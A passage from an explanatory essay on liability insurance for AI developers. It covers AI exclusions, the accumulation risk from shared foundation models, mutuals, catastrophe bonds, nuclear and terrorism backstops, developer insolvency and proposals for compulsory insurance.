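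Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a claim that wrongly accuses it of using AI. More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but does not have to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. But a lawyer Jergler interviewed expects the rise in filings to lead to wider use soon, and Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

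A policy without an AI exclusion may not pay either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims, which the plaintiffs had framed as negligent design. Families who sue over chatbots make similar allegations about design, so developers can't safely count on their older policies.

The size of a payment can also depend on what counts as one claim. Suppose a policy pays up to $25 million per claim, and 30 families sue over a single attack. If a court treats the suits as one claim, the insurer owes at most $25 million. If it treats them as 30, the insurer could owe up to $750 million, unless the policy also has an annual limit. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies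 should state in advance what makes losses related, such as a shared faulty dataset, because time and place are poor guides for digital losses.

### Failures of an upstream model

Trout and colleagues think the most workable way to control accumulation risk for now is to also exclude losses from failures of the foundation model that a customer's product runs on, including hallucinations, outages and hidden defects.

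The exclusion greatly reduces the capital the insurer needs. In the earlier example of 100,000 customers who share a model with a 0.4% yearly chance of failing, the exclusion cuts the insurer's 0.5% ES from $4.0 billion to $55 million and the premium from about $4,600 to about $500. If the model fails, the customer must cover the $50,000 claim itself or try to recover it from the model's provider, but standard contracts cap what the provider owes. Providers promise to protect customers against some copyright claims, but not generally against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

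Insurers will also find the exclusion hard to enforce. An adjuster investigating a false answer has to find out whether it came from the foundation model or from the customer's own instructions, data or software. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model and checking the customer's documents and settings, which is possible only if the customer kept detailed logs. Few claims would be large enough to justify the work.

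If a court rejected the exclusion, the same ruling could apply to every policy that used it. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of this after a failure, its ES is about $450 million, eight times what it would be if the exclusion were certain to hold. Insurers have already faced this risk with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. An appeal court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024.

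### Mutuals owned by developers

A $20 billion loss would far exceed the limit of any of these policies. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, for example, would leave $19.7 billion uncovered. Trout and colleagues discuss several ways to pay for losses on this scale. The first is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading AI developers would fund it and cover one another's catastrophes. American nuclear operators already insure their plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

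If a mutual covers the top layer, its members have to provide the capital for that layer instead of ordinary insurers. Only three companies dominate the market for foundation models, and three is the worst size for a pool when the limit is $10 billion and the tail index is 0.7. Each member would then need $3.1 billion of capital, compared with $1.9 billion on its own. A court ruling that made all three liable could also exhaust the mutual when every member needed it.

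The better argument for a mutual is its effect on behaviour. Members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to inspect each other's safety work and to fund research that no company would pay for alone. They also understand the technology far better than an outside insurer. But they are competitors, and each would have to let an insurer partly owned by its rivals examine its most valuable secrets.

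### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors outside the insurance industry. They pay the principal into a trust and receive above-market interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the trust uses some or all of the principal to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

Suppose an insurer has sold the chat assistant's developer a $300 million policy at alpha = 0.7. The insurer then issues a $100 million bond that pays for losses between $200 million and $300 million. Its VaR falls from $300 million to $200 million, and it doesn't face the risk of a reinsurer failing, because the investors' money is already in a trust. The bond's expected payout is $2.1 million a year. If the insurer kept that layer, the expected payout and a 10% return on the capital would cost it $11.9 million a year. The bond is therefore worth issuing if investors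 want less than $11.9 million a year on top of the interest the trust earns.

This saving depends on the bond paying whenever the insurer does. If the bond doesn't pay, the insurer still owes the whole $300 million. Many catastrophe bonds use a simpler trigger, such as the measured strength of an earthquake, but Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has found an equivalent for AI. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but harmful advice can lead to thousands of claims without either.

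Investors may be able to bear heavy-tailed losses that insurers can't. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) simulates a family of heavy-tailed losses and concludes that reinsuring them takes more capital than covering each one separately. That conclusion is too broad, because pooling does save capital when contracts have low limits. Instead of reinsurance, the paper suggests mixing small amounts of these losses into well-diversified investment portfolios. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* similarly finds that companies already bearing infinite-mean losses gain nothing by sharing them among themselves, but that both sides can gain if an outsider more tolerant of risk takes on some of the losses.

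However, AI is an awkward risk for such investors because a disaster bad enough to trigger an AI bond could also bring down the shares in their portfolios, which is rarely true of a hurricane. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, so they are unlikely to take on much AI risk soon.

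### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has already divided one kind of catastrophe between insurers, an industry and the state. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Trout and colleagues describe it, a $20 billion nuclear accident would cost

- ordinary insurers the first $500 million or so;
- the nuclear industry as a whole the next $13 billion or so;
- the government the remaining $6.5 billion.

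The insurers know the most they can lose, so they can hold capital for it and price the first layer without estimating how bad the worst accident could be. The industry's layer needs little capital in advance, because the operators pay their shares only after an accident. Sharing the payment gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. Trout and colleagues add that the system has brought the government a modest net income, although a long run without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the charge for the top layer was adequate.

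The second layer would be harder to copy for AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, so each one's share of the $13 billion is about $130 million. If three AI developers split the same sum, each would owe about $4.3 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but the same charge would bankrupt smaller developers.

CSIS also notes that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator, while a faulty model can cause losses at thousands of businesses in many industries. A law would have to specify which of these losses count as one catastrophe and who decides. The three layers therefore suit a claim against a developer better than many claims against its customers.

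### The terrorism backstop

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders whose loans required insurance could no longer meet the terms, which grounded planes and stopped construction projects. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 in response. Under its current terms, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders.

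If the same terms applied to the 100,000 customers who share a foundation model, a failure would cost the insurer about $1.0 billion instead of $5 billion. The insurer's ES would fall from $4.0 billion to about $0.8 billion, and the premium from about $4,600 to about $1,300.

The government's expected cost would be about $160 per customer a year. The premium would fall by 20 times that amount, because the government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand. This is the best economic argument for a public backstop, but taxpayers would bear a very large risk without being paid for it.

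By making cover cheaper, the backstop would weaken the reward for caution. A customer that moved to an unrelated model would save about $600 a year in premium, compared with about $3,900 without the backstop. Insurers would also have less reason to find out which models their customers use. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They prefer a structure like the nuclear one, in which the industry pays a large share before the government pays anything.

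CSIS agrees, and recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI now but phase it in once better data on losses are available. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored the CSIS paper. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated, because policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But CSIS overlooks the effect on behaviour. A promise to pay for catastrophes makes risky choices cheaper from the day it takes effect, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

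### When the developer cannot pay

Without a backstop, people harmed by a developer can collect only what its insurers and its own assets cover. Suppose a start-up with $20 million of assets and a $50 million policy causes a loss of $135 million. Its victims can receive at most $70 million, or 52 cents on the dollar. They may get less, because banks that lent against the company's assets are normally paid first. At alpha = 0.7, a loss would exceed $70 million in about one year in 20.

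A bankrupt developer may also have no policy by the time its victims sue. Many liability policies, including Testudo's, are "claims-made", which means they cover only claims brought while the policy is in force. Victims of a chatbot may take years to sue. If the developer closes and stops paying premiums before then, their claims may not be covered, even if it was insured when the harm occurred.

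The prospect of bankruptcy also reduces demand for insurance. Because the start-up has only $20 million to lose, it would pay an average of $5.9 million a year in claims without cover, whereas the $50 million policy costs $12.6 million. Part of that premium would go towards compensating victims whom the start-up could not have paid itself, so its owners have little reason to buy the policy unless a customer, a lender or the law requires it. They also have too little reason to make the product safer, because they would lose no more than $20 million even if the product caused a $10 billion loss.

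Trout and colleagues describe a proposal that would leave fewer victims unpaid. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the rest of the industry would owe the remaining damages, which would give every developer a reason to watch for reckless rivals. But careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by careless ones, and a start-up with few assets could still take large risks at the others' expense.

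### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require cover in advance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on them to make AI companies buy liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power. Bengio expects insurers to examine developers' safety work before agreeing to insure them, which would put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for motorists in 1927, and nearly every other state followed.

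The law would have to set a minimum amount, and the right amount depends on alpha, which is uncertain. A $50 million policy would be ample at alpha = 2, where a loss exceeds it about once in 2,500 years. At alpha = 0.7, a loss exceeds it about once in 15 years, and a developer would need $1.9 billion of cover to reduce that to once in 200 years. Most developers couldn't meet a minimum of that size while specialist insurers offer no more than $50 million. In practice it would ban every developer that couldn't insure itself, which would favour the largest companies.

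Whether insurers would make AI safer is also uncertain. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced few security requirements. The ransoms these insurers paid may even have helped finance the criminals. Legally requiring AI developers to buy insurance could make this worse, because developers who need a certificate will look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are private companies with no duty to consider the public interest, so mandatory insurance would let them decide who may develop AI.

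Independent audits could help, if the auditors are strict. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that auditors chosen and paid by the developers would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. An auditor chosen by the insurer would have better incentives, since the insurer loses money when a dangerous product passes. But under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer pays $50 million whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference.

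A law could instead require minimum funds and let each developer choose how to provide them, through a policy, a captive or money in a trust. This would suit a company like Anthropic, which could set aside $1.9 billion without an insurer's help. The law would protect victims only if developers could not withdraw the money when they got into financial trouble. It would also lose the outside inspection that Bengio wants, and it would still exclude start-ups unless the minimum rose with the number of users or the power of the model. A minimum that rose this way would leave the victims of small developers with less protection, even though small developers are the most likely to go bankrupt.
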